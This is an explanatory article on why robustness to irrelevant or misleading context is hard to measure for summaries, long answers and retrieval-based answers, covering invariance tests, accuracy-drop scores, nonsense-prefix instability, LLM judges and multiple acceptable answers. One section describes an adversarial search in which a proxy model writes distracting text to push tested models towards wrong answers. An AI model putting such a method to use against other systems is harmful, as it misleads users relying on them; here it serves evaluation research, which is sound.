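# Why robustness is hard to measure in summaries, long answers and retrieval-based answers

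## What a robustness test assumes

A language model's robustness is its ability to keep doing a task well when the input changes in a way that should make no difference, such as a typo, a reworded question, or an irrelevant paragraph pasted above the question. To measure robustness, researchers deliberately make such changes, called perturbations, and compare the model's results with and without them.

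Many perturbations add context, which means everything in the input besides the request, such as documents, earlier messages and search results. Contextual robustness is a model's ability to keep performing the intended task when the added context is irrelevant or misleading. It is fairly simple to measure when each question has a ground truth, an answer fixed in advance that a marker can use to judge the model's output right or wrong. It is much harder to measure for summaries, long answers and answers based on retrieved documents.

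### Three kinds of task

In summarisation, the model shortens a text that the user supplies. For example, a user might ask for the main points of a forty-page bridge inspection report in three bullets. In open-ended question answering, the user supplies only a question that has no single answer, such as "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step before the model answers. When an employee asks how much leave a new parent gets, the system finds passages in the staff handbook and adds them to the input, and the model uses them to write its answer.

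Summaries and explanatory answers are open-ended generation, meaning many different texts would be acceptable. A RAG answer can also be open-ended, or it can be as short as "sixteen weeks".

The tasks also differ in their permitted source, which is the text or knowledge the output must be based on. A summary of the bridge report must be based on that report. An answer about Rome, with no document attached, can only use the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The handbook is the obvious source for the parental-leave question, but it is unclear from the question alone whether the model may add things it already knows.

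### Supported by the source, or true

Factual consistency, which many researchers call faithfulness, means that the source text supports the output's claims. Factuality means that those claims are true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful summary. An article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says that the FDA rejected it. That summary is also false, since the FDA did approve the vaccine. But if the article had misprinted the year as 2017, a summary that copied the misprint would be factually consistent but untrue. If the summary silently corrected the year, it would be true but no longer consistent with the article.

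Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally. They treat an answer as a set of claims and compare it with a reference answer. By the faithfulness criterion, the answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. By the factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that happens to be false. They distinguish four cases, which look like this for the question "What is the capital of Wisconsin?" with the reference "Madison":

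| Answer | Does the reference support all of it? | Is it factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Madison | yes | yes |
| Madison, on the shore of Lake Michigan | no | no, Madison is inland |
| Milwaukee | no | no |
| Madison, which stands between two lakes | no | yes |

The two criteria give different results only for the answer with the true extra detail. That answer should pass for a trivia question, but someone who asks for a summary may not want a true detail that is not in the source. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and RAG.

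Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both faults, which makes them hard to tell apart. *HalluLens* (2025) tries to fix this by using "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the user's input or the training data, and treating truth about the world separately, with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

### The invariance test

The basic robustness experiment is the invariance test, which changes something that should not matter and checks whether the result stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to language model testing under that name, as part of a method called CheckList. One of the paper's tasks was sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The test swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada. The swap doesn't affect the complaint or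 compliment, so the model's label should stay the same. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these cases, and 13.4% when the change was adding a random web link or user handle.

CheckList has a separate type of test for changes that should move the answer in a known direction. If someone appends "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment should not become more positive. The test designer has to decide in advance which changes should affect the answer and which should not, because this can't be determined from the model's output.

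The idea is older than language models. Software engineers have long faced what they call the oracle problem: for many programs nobody knows the correct output for a given input, or finding it costs too much. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, gets around this by checking how several outputs relate to one another. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a check as an implication between a relation on the inputs and a relation on the outputs:

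R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the model, x the original input and x′ the changed one. If x′ is a paraphrase of x, then f(x′) should equal f(x). In one case, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence follows from another. It replied "neutral" to the original input, but said that the sentence does follow when the input was paraphrased. The tester can tell that the two replies cannot both be right without knowing which one is wrong.

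An invariance test has the advantage of running on unlabelled text. But a sentiment model that calls every tweet positive passes every invariance test, because its output never changes.

"The same result" is also harder to define when the output is longer than a label. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from the literature and found that equivalence, by far the simplest output relation, was also the most common. Equivalence means identical text when the output is a fixed label, but free-form answers can share a meaning without sharing wording, so they used a small language model to score the similarity of two answers and set a cut-off. When they checked 937 reported failures by hand, about 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, most of which they attributed to limits of metamorphic testing on any language task.

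### The usual score

Most published figures combine the invariance test with an answer key. Let y be the ground truth for an item, and let m(output, y) be 1 if the marker accepts the output and 0 if not. The score is then

drop = average of m(f(x), y) − average of m(f(x′), y)

or in words, accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the changed inputs, with both halves marked against the same y.

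In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with clean inputs and 72.0% when an irrelevant random document accompanied the question. That is a drop of 12.4 percentage points, or 14.7% in relative terms. Lee and colleagues state their average results as relative declines, so it helps to check which measure a headline figure uses.

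The subtraction also hides changes that cancel out. If a perturbation turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the drop in accuracy is zero, while an invariance test on the same data would count twenty changes.

For the drop to mean loss of robustness, three things have to be true of the items:

- There is one right answer, or a list of them short enough to write down. Otherwise there is no y.
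- The added or altered text does not change which answer is right. Otherwise the second half of the subtraction uses the wrong y.
- The marker recognises a right answer in whatever wording the model chooses. Otherwise m measures wording.

Experimenters know that changing a question can change its correct answer, and they handle this risk in different ways. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ground truth fixed while adding distracting text to multiple-choice questions, and uses a classifier to discard any question whose meaning has shifted. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) assumes that the meaning survives, though its harshest setting puts typing errors into half the words of a question. It compares the changed questions with the originals by word frequencies and by the overall spread of meanings across the dataset, which can show that the two sets are similar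 overall but not that any particular question still has the same answer.

### A capital city and a bridge report

A robustness test might put a paragraph about Milwaukee, Wisconsin's largest city, in front of the earlier question about the state's capital. The only right answer is still Madison, whatever the paragraph says about Milwaukee. Marking takes a little care. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka uses the same city to point out that "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings, so a marker that requires an exact match would fail a good answer. A slightly more lenient rule solves that. If the model now answers Milwaukee, the paragraph misled it, and the drop in accuracy fairly measures that effect.

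It is hard to write down y for the request to summarise the bridge report in three bullets, because a great many good summaries would differ in wording, emphasis and selection. Raschka also describes three flawed summaries of a technical report, with no obvious ranking among them. One is accurate but leaves out the main limitation, another covers every result but needs five bullets, and a third is concise and well organised but gets a number wrong.

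Comparing the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs directly, without an answer key, does not help much, because a model that samples its words can produce two different summaries from the same input. The difference between repeated samples is the noise floor, and a perturbation has to change the output by more than that before anyone can say it had an effect.

Adding context can change what the model takes the request to be asking, which is called task re-interpretation. If the user worried about the repair budget in an earlier message, the model may take the request to mean "tell me what matters for the budget" and lead its summary with costs. That summary is different, and quite possibly better. Re-interpretation is sometimes a mistake and sometimes what a sensible assistant ought to do, but a score that holds y fixed counts both as failure.

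Even removing text can have this effect. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes relations for summarisation in which the tester removes or replaces sentences in the input and expects an equivalent output. Whether that expectation is fair depends on which sentences the tester chooses. If the tester removes the only sentence about a cracked support, the summary should change.

A robustness test also needs a marker to grade the outputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists preferences, rubrics and live comparisons between models as the fallbacks when there is no unique reference answer. The marker is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) find that such judges are far more reliable on simple yes-or-no checks than on richly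 structured criteria. They therefore have people describe the structure of a good answer, including sets of acceptable options and the relative importance of facts, and then convert the description mechanically into a flat checklist. The checklist replaces the reference answer y and is well suited to measuring coverage, the share of the required content that an output contains. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list, and for a summary that depends on what the user wanted.

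LLM judges can make serious errors even when grading answers to short factual questions rather than summaries. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 such answers and then gave the same answers to seven judges. When the instructions stressed support from the reference, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 110 of the 300 answers written by one small model, Llama-3-8B. When the instructions asked for factual correctness instead, it wrongly rejected 20. The choice of judge matters too, since Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected only 27 under the first set of instructions.

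Good answers often got failing marks because they included true extra details. When Valjakka and colleagues removed these details, the share of good answers that failed fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In a robustness test, if added context leads a model to write longer answers, this kind of marker will still report a drop in accuracy even when every added sentence is true.

### Where the published figures come from

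Users of these systems mostly want free text, and the input often mixes useful material with noise. Lee and colleagues write that agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) run into faulty tool outputs, wrong search results and irrelevant chat history, while the usual benchmarks give them clean inputs. Their benchmark adds this kind of noise to eleven datasets, but none of them requires a summary or a long explanation.

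Robustness tests typically use tasks with short, fixed answers. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a benchmark that uses exam questions and mathematics problems to check consistency under paraphrase and reordered answer choices. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the effects of paraphrasing multiple-choice questions. Cho and colleagues found 17 relations for summarisation in the literature, but ran their own half a million tests on four other tasks: sentiment, inference between sentences, relations between named things, and questions about a passage. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), on models that answer questions about images, acknowledges the mismatch between multiple-choice benchmarks and free-form use. It proposes removing the answer options, letting the model write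 freely, and comparing its answer with a ground truth.

There are good reasons to test robustness with short answers. They are easy to mark, and two laboratories marking the same outputs will get the same score. But it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of how well a model will handle a cluttered request for a report.

Kodavali and Singh include a test they call open-ended generation, which shows how hard it is to extend their method to open-ended answers. They use IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as how many responses to give or how many words to write. One original prompt asks for exactly two names that people call God. The modified prompt asks for four, and the checker is updated to match. Llama-3.1-8B passed the first version but repeated the same name over and over on the second. Across models, performance fell by 2.85%. But asking for four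 names instead of two changes the right answer, so the 2.85% compares performance on two different requests instead of measuring the effect of a change that should make no difference. The checker would also have accepted any names, as long as there were enough of them.

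## Tests with an answer key: what they measure and where ambiguity remains

School arithmetic suits robustness tests because the answer is a number and anyone can check whether an extra sentence changes it. If Maria has eleven apples and gives away four, she has seven left, and a remark about her brother's age doesn't change that. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested such additions in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) and found that irrelevant information could make models' arithmetic reasoning substantially worse.

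In 2025, Yang, Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Their benchmark builds each grade-school problem from a graph of reasoning steps and inserts distractors at precise points, so the tester does not have to judge by eye whether a sentence is irrelevant. The distractors led models to choose wrong chains of steps and make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

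### Searching for a distraction that works

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Adaptive Distraction* that fixed distractions have limited effect on newer models. They therefore use the tested model's failures to guide how the distractions are written. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Focus* by Huang and colleagues, describes the procedure in detail.

The procedure starts from a multiple-choice question with one right answer and several wrong ones. A second language model, called the proxy, sees all of them and writes extra text meant to push the tested model towards a particular wrong answer. It does this once for each wrong answer, so a question with three wrong options produces three distracting versions. The tested model then answers each version five times. If r is the share of correct answers, the search gives that version the value

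V = exp(2 / r) / depth

where depth is the number of rounds of additions so far. In the first round, a version that the model still gets right four times out of five has a value of about 12. A version that it gets right only once in five has a value of about 22,000. The search therefore goes straight to the versions that already give the model trouble, and the proxy adds more text to those. Any version that the model gets wrong all five times goes into the results.

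The proxy's new question may be at most ten times as long as the old one, because long inputs hurt performance on their own. Each version must also pass the meaning-shift classifier, a language model prompted to compare the two questions.

Huang and colleagues tried this on seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mean accuracy fell from 0.843 on the original questions to 0.323 on the distracting ones. The comparison conditions are just as informative. When they only padded the questions with redundant explanation, accuracy was 0.757. When a model wrote a distraction in a single attempt, with no search, it was 0.774. So nearly all of the damage came from the search. (Their text gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop as 49.5%, but 0.495 is the accuracy it had left. It fell by 38 percentage points, from 0.879.)

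In a larger run on 1,200 questions, the average fall across the seven models and four datasets was 45 points, and Wang and colleagues also report an average drop of over 45%. These are worst-case figures, since the search keeps only the versions that defeat the model. They show that short, coherent distractions can mislead a good model, which matters if someone might write one on purpose, but not how often an ordinary stray paragraph would do so. The 0.774 comes closer to measuring that, though even those distractions were written to mislead.

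The method works only if the distracting version of a question has the same correct answer as the original, so Huang and colleagues had people check. Five computer science undergraduates compared 800 original questions, 200 from each dataset, with their distracting versions. They judged that the answer was unchanged for 99% of the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and for 91% of those from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The other 9% on CommonsenseQA are a real source of error in the answer key, but even if all of them counted unfairly against GPT-4o-mini, they would explain only about nine of the 64 points it lost on that dataset.

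A harder problem is deciding what counts as irrelevant. One original question is "How does drinking coffee affect your growth?", and the correct option is that it has no effect. The distracting version adds that some studies suggest too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so affect growth. Given this version, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the option that coffee will prevent you from growing taller, and its output gave the information provided as the reason.

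The question's meaning hasn't changed, so the filter was right to keep it. But the added sentence is relevant as weak evidence for a wrong answer, and we would expect a model that has learned to answer from supplied documents to use it. Whether that is a mistake depends on which source the model is allowed to use, and the question doesn't specify this.

In another case, the question was where it never stops raining. The added text mentions one city's reputation for overcast skies and the frequent rain in the tropics, and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered England. Nothing in the added text supports that answer, so this is clearly distraction. Both cases count as the same failure in the accuracy figure.

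Some evidence suggests that the models' errors did not come only from misinterpreting what the user wanted. Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell models to focus on the key parts of the question. This should have helped a good deal if the models had misjudged how to treat the extra text, but the largest gain was 2.6 points, and two of the seven models got slightly worse. Further training on pairs of right and wrong answers helped much more, raising Phi-3.5-mini from 0.195 to 0.680 on questions held back from training. That gain is harder to interpret because the model may have got better at ignoring distractions, or it may have learned that the extra text in this kind of test is meant to mislead.

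Every step of this procedure uses the answer key. The wrong options provide targets for the proxy, and the share of correct answers guides the search and determines when it stops. A request to summarise the bridge report has no list of wrong summaries. A tester could use an LLM judge to score the summaries, but the search could then exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

### Nonsense in front of the question

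Distracting text that supports a wrong answer combines two effects, the burden of extra text and the influence of its content. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) removed the second effect by using meaningless text. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, excluding any that are common in English, and joined them into passages that begin, for example, "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". They placed each passage, which was 10,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) or about 21,000 characters long, before an ordinary benchmark question.

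This is about as unambiguous as a robustness test can be, because nobody could mistake the passage for evidence or for a hint about what the user wants. The answer key therefore stays valid without a filter.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones, have no answer options. Zhang and colleagues call these two open-ended, but each question has a single reference answer. Every model answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each of ten passages. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to its lowest level. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the key.

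Let s_i0 be the probability that the model gets question i right with no added context, and s_ij the probability with passage j in front. The change for that question is

Δ_i = (average of s_ij over the ten passages) − s_i0

so a negative number means harm. The average of Δ_i over all questions is the usual drop in accuracy with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues add two other measures:

instability = average of |Δ_i| over all questions

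worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δ_i over the worst 10% of questions)

Instability ignores the direction of each change, so gains and losses can't cancel. Worst-tail degradation measures how bad things get for the questions that suffer most. A made-up example with four questions shows how the measures come apart:

| Question | Correct without passage | Correct with passage | Change in points |
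|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| B | 30% | 65% | +35 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| D | 50% | 55% | +5 |

Average accuracy is 62.5% in both columns, so the usual score shows no effect. Instability is (40 + 35 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 20 points. With only four questions, the worst tail has to be the worst quarter, which is question A alone, so worst-tail degradation is 40 points. The average would badly mislead someone whose work depends on questions like A.

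### Taking out the noise

Random variation inflates both new measures, but not the plain average. In question C, the passage makes no difference, yet with 20 samples on each side, the two observed percentages will still differ by about 10 points on average by chance. Instability includes that difference whichever direction it goes. Worst-tail degradation is affected more because it is calculated from the questions that look worst, and some of them look bad only because of an unlucky batch of samples.

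Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers given without any passage. For each question, they draw one simulated baseline group and ten simulated passage groups from those 20 answers. All the groups come from the same condition, so any difference between them must be due to chance. They compute both measures on the simulated data, repeat this 1,000 times, and subtract each measure's average from its observed value.

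GPT-5.5's observed worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro was 20.6 points, but the noise floor was 10.6, so about half of the apparent degradation was due to chance. Subtracting the noise floor leaves 10.0 points. A check that used half of the samples to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure them gave 12.0 points.

The table below shows each model's largest corrected figure on any of the four benchmarks, so numbers in the same row may come from different benchmarks.

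| Model | Largest average shift | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

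GPT-4.1's worst tail is nearly twice as bad as GPT-5.5's, although the two look equally robust by the usual score, with neither moving by more than 0.9 points on average. Mistral Large 3 has the highest worst-tail figure, on GPQA, but the estimate is rough because the tail is only 19 questions. The split-sample check put it at 61.7, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8.

Average scores sometimes change more than the paper's title suggests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from a page of gibberish, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. A low instability score can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 scores only 1.0 for instability on HLE, but it answers just 3.8% of those questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy has very little room to fall.

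### Which questions change

The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together account for 88.3% of the change. These questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. Sampling noise can't explain this, because each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

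With written distractions, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that for any two models, about 82% of questions were either vulnerable in both or resistant in both. This is probably because a written distraction works through its content, so a misleading sentence about caffeine misleads many models in the same way. Nonsense has no such content and seems instead to change answers that were already unstable, which differ from model to model. A result for GPT-5.4 fits this explanation. When a passage was added, its performance tended to change more on questions it had answered inconsistently without one (a correlation of 0.21), though the inconsistency did not predict whether performance would improve or worsen.

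One published example shows how small the difference can be. The question is 22 / 2 + 9. Without a passage, GPT-5.4 first wrote 19, then worked through the sum, got 20, and corrected itself. With the nonsense passage in front, it also wrote 19 first, but then miscalculated 11 + 9 as 19. The prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation, and both times the model answered before calculating.

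Letting models reason before they answer helps. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

Zhang and colleagues also tried putting more natural kinds of irrelevant text before the questions: random words, random web pages, and a chat history in which the model had answered 20 other questions. All of them caused instability. The chat history caused the most, perhaps because it looks most like the task. The different kinds of text tended to affect the same questions, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Length mattered less than one might expect, since even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

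### Does ambiguity explain the changes?

The unstable questions may be badly written. If a question has two reasonable readings and the key accepts only one, a small disturbance could switch the model from one reading to the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking three models to flag any question that was ambiguous or left out information needed to answer it. At least one model flagged 42.1% of the questions, a high share for benchmarks that are supposed to have one right answer per question. But the models rarely agreed. Two or more flagged only 16.9% of the questions, and all three flagged 5.3%.

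The number of flags did not predict how GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. In one set of estimates, its correlation was −0.01 with the direction of the change and +0.02 with the size. A strong link would have shown up across 1,690 questions, but a weak one might not have, because the flags measure ambiguity poorly. Most of the flagged questions had only one vote, and the analysis treats the count as exact. Zhang and colleagues did not check the flags against human judgement, reasoning that most people lack the expertise to tell whether such questions are ambiguous.

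Their analysis of errors gives a different view. They took the questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy moved by more than 20%, and had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to each and name the mistake. One of the categories is "wrong problem", where the model has in effect answered a different question. These are the shares of compared pairs in that category:

| Benchmark | Errors that the nonsense removed | Errors that the nonsense introduced |
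|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| GPQA | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| HLE | 31.4% | 19.4% |
| SimpleQA | 2.1% | 0.8% |

The two columns are shares of different totals, so comparing them directly does not show whether nonsense helps models read questions properly. The published percentages for HLE fit 70 pairs from improved questions and 160 from degraded ones. If those are the totals, the nonsense removed about 22 wrong-problem errors in the sample and introduced about 31. The same arithmetic for MMLU-Pro gives about 20 removed and 12 introduced. By these estimates, the nonsense did not consistently help models solve the right problem.

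One of the improved questions asks which of these vowels does not have a vertical axis of symmetry, and lists ten letters, including E and Z. Without a passage, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is asymmetrical but isn't a vowel. With the nonsense passage in front, it chose E, the answer in the key. The list also includes V, W and X, so the question was written carelessly, and reading "vowels" as "letters" is an understandable mistake. The model changed its reading of the question even though the added text gave it no reason to.

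However, the categories can be hard to separate. Another question asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer can sell a saw without a short-term loss, when the saw has $13 in direct costs and $10 in overheads. The key's answer is $13, because economists leave fixed costs out of short-run decisions. GPT-5.4 answered $23 without the passage and $13 with it. The grading model classified $23 as the result of a wrong rule, but it could equally be the answer to a different question, since a shopkeeper might well expect the price to cover the overheads.

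More reasoning does not always stop a model from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 still sometimes made these errors on its high reasoning setting, although most of its calculation mistakes had gone. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) had found that more computing time when answering makes models more robust, but it likewise limited this finding to unambiguous tasks.

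### From short answers to free text

These results give good reason to distrust a stable average in any robustness test, including one on summaries. If meaningless text can make some short answers better and others worse, it can presumably do the same to longer ones, and an average quality score would again hide the changes. But nobody can infer from these results how large the effect would be in summaries, because instability and worst-tail degradation are both calculated from the probability of a correct answer, which a summary does not have without an answer key.

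The finding on ambiguity carries over least of all. Adding nonsense to a question can't favour one reading over another, so there is no particular reason for the answer to change, even if the question is thoroughly ambiguous. Real context often does favour one reading, as the user's worry about the repair budget did for the bridge report. Benchmark writers also try to remove ambiguity and treat a question with two readings as a defect, whereas a request for a summary leaves the choice of content open.

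## Many acceptable outputs: why a changed text is not yet an error

Even if the model knows exactly what the user wants from the bridge report, many different sets of three bullets would do the job. The tester therefore has to replace the single answer y with A, the set of acceptable outputs. The marker then checks whether an output belongs to A, and the usual score becomes

drop = share of outputs in A for the original input − share of outputs in A for the changed input

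If the perturbation doesn't change the task, both halves use the same set of acceptable outputs, A. For a question about the capital of Wisconsin, A contains "Madison" and its rewordings, so the result is the same as the old score.

Even some short requests have acceptable answers that are not rewordings of the reference answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of naming three cities in Europe. If the reference answer is Paris, Rome and Madrid, then Oslo, Vienna and Lisbon is just as good. A program could check answers to that request against a list of European cities. Nobody can list all the good summaries of a report, so the tester has to describe A by conditions, such as "the report supports every claim" and "the summary mentions the cracked support". The quality of a summary is also a matter of degree, so A depends on how good the tester requires a summary to be.

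### Three summaries of one auction

*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) prints a news story about the glowing letters that stood above Yankee Stadium, a baseball ground in New York. The letters had been up since 1976. Their owner, the former Yankees player Reggie Jackson, bought them after the stadium's last game in 2008. They failed to sell at Sotheby's, where the estimate was $300,000 to $600,000. The only person who raised a paddle, at $260,000, was a Sotheby's employee trying to get the bidding started.

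Here are three made-up summaries of that story:

| Summary | Facts in common with the first | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The letters failed to sell. The estimate was at least $300,000. The only bid was $260,000, and it came from a Sotheby's employee. | 4 of 4 | yes |
| The letters failed to sell. Reggie Jackson owns them. He bought them after the stadium's last game in 2008. They had been up since 1976. | 1 of 4 | yes |
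| The letters sold to a Sotheby's employee, who bid $260,000. The estimate was at least $300,000. | 3 of 4 | no |

If the first summary is the reference, the false one scores three times as high as the second sound one. Distance from a single reference measures how much a writer's choices differ from those of the person who wrote the reference, and errors are only part of that difference. In a robustness test, added context might move a model from the first sound summary to the second. The score would fall from 4 to 1 even though nothing was wrong with the output.

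### How much people differ

Human writers make different choices all the time. Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. In one version of the task, people covered whatever they thought most important. In the other, the summary had to answer three questions about the article. The articles averaged 16.59 sentences, and this is how many of those sentences people highlighted:

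| Highlighted by | Free choice | Three questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person | 5.413 | 4.524 |
| at least three people | 0.627 | 1.392 |
| all five people | 0.028 | 0.251 |

With a free choice, all five people agreed on about three sentences in the entire collection of 100 articles.

That somewhat overstates the disagreement, because an article can give the same fact twice. The auction story gives its estimate twice, so two people could take it from different sentences. Kryściński and colleagues also noticed that the writers identified the main topic. People seem to agree on the gist but differ on what else to include.

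The three questions narrowed the choice a good deal. For the auction story, the questions were when the sale took place, who owned the sign and when the letters went up. Both of the printed summaries written to answer them give the day, the owner and the years 1976 and 2008. Of the two written freely, one mentions baseball memorabilia in the same sale and the other gives the estimate. So a more specific request makes A smaller but doesn't reduce it to one text. In *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), annotators were told which aspect of a story to cover, and all five still agreed on only 6.8% of the selected sentences. In *HighRES* (2019), ten people highlighted each of 50 articles, and their choices also varied widely. The paper attributes this to differing opinions about what matters.

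Good summaries of the same text can score low against each other on standard metrics such as ROUGE. ROUGE scores a summary from 0 to 100 by the words and phrases it shares with human-written references, and 79% of the summarisation papers surveyed in *References Matter* (2025) used it. The same study scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same text. On ROUGE-L, a version that looks for words in the same order, the averages for three datasets were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9. In GUMSum, the dataset that averaged 27.5, three trained raters gave the human summaries 4.48 out of 5 for consistency with the source and 4.22 for relevance.

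The choice of reference can also change which model scores highest. *References Matter* reports that when each article had one reference, two random draws of references often produced quite different ROUGE rankings of the same models. One common version of ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to match the stability of BERTScore, a metric that compares meanings, with one reference. Extra references help because each shows another part of A, but even ten summaries are a small sample of all the good ones.

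### Short questions with several right answers

Even factual questions often have several plausible answers, though for years researchers marked them against a single one. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. The workers also rewrote the questions so that each answer had its own version. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In the test set, 44% had one, 24% had two, 16% had three and 16% had four or more.

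The question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has more than one acceptable answer, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity often appears only after some research, so a test designer who reads the question carefully can still miss it. In the original dataset, people's answers to the same question matched only 49.2% of the time, largely because of ambiguous questions.

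Min and colleagues score a list of answers by combining precision, the share of the given answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers given:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that gives only the premiere date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Under the old method, it would have scored 1 or 0, depending on which date was in the answer key.

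*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) extended this to long answers. It contains paragraphs answering 6,316 of the ambiguous questions, such as who ruled France in 1830. France had two rulers that year because of a revolution, and a good paragraph names both and explains why. A paragraph counts as correct if someone who has read it could answer each of the more specific questions. This test defines A by a condition, so any wording that meets the condition is acceptable.

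When two trained writers answered the same ASQA question, their answers had a ROUGE-L overlap of 49.6 out of 100. The figure was 16.9 for ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' answers to broad questions such as how animals perceive colours. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the ASQA writers worked from the same list of short answers, which probably raised their agreement. Yet even with the same facts and instructions, their answers reached only about half the maximum overlap.

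Later work found the same problem elsewhere. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) had five search models answer 49,938 questions 16 times each, then had four other models check whether the evidence supported any answer that differed from the answer key. They found valid alternatives for 19.0% of the questions, and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a set that requires several steps of search. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that AmbigQA's own answer sets contain missing interpretations, unsupported interpretations and wrong answers, and its evaluation uses a repaired set of only 100 questions.

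A question can have several right answers without being ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict under any single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. By this standard, 206 of the AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not.

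Lee, Park and colleagues also include questions like "How should I organise my desk?", which has one meaning but any number of compatible answers. Summarisation is much more like the desk question than the Georgia question. In the film and French rulers examples, the answer key is too short because the question can be read in more than one way. For the bridge report, the set of acceptable outputs, A, is enormous even when the task is interpreted exactly as the user intended.

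A marker can also accept too many answers. *FinInteract* (2026) reports that, on 200 AmbigQA questions, models often gave a valid answer to a reading the user had not intended. GPT-4o asked which reading was meant only 2.5% of the time. A marker that accepts answers to every valid reading would pass those answers, so A should contain only acceptable answers to the question the user meant.

### A noise floor for free text

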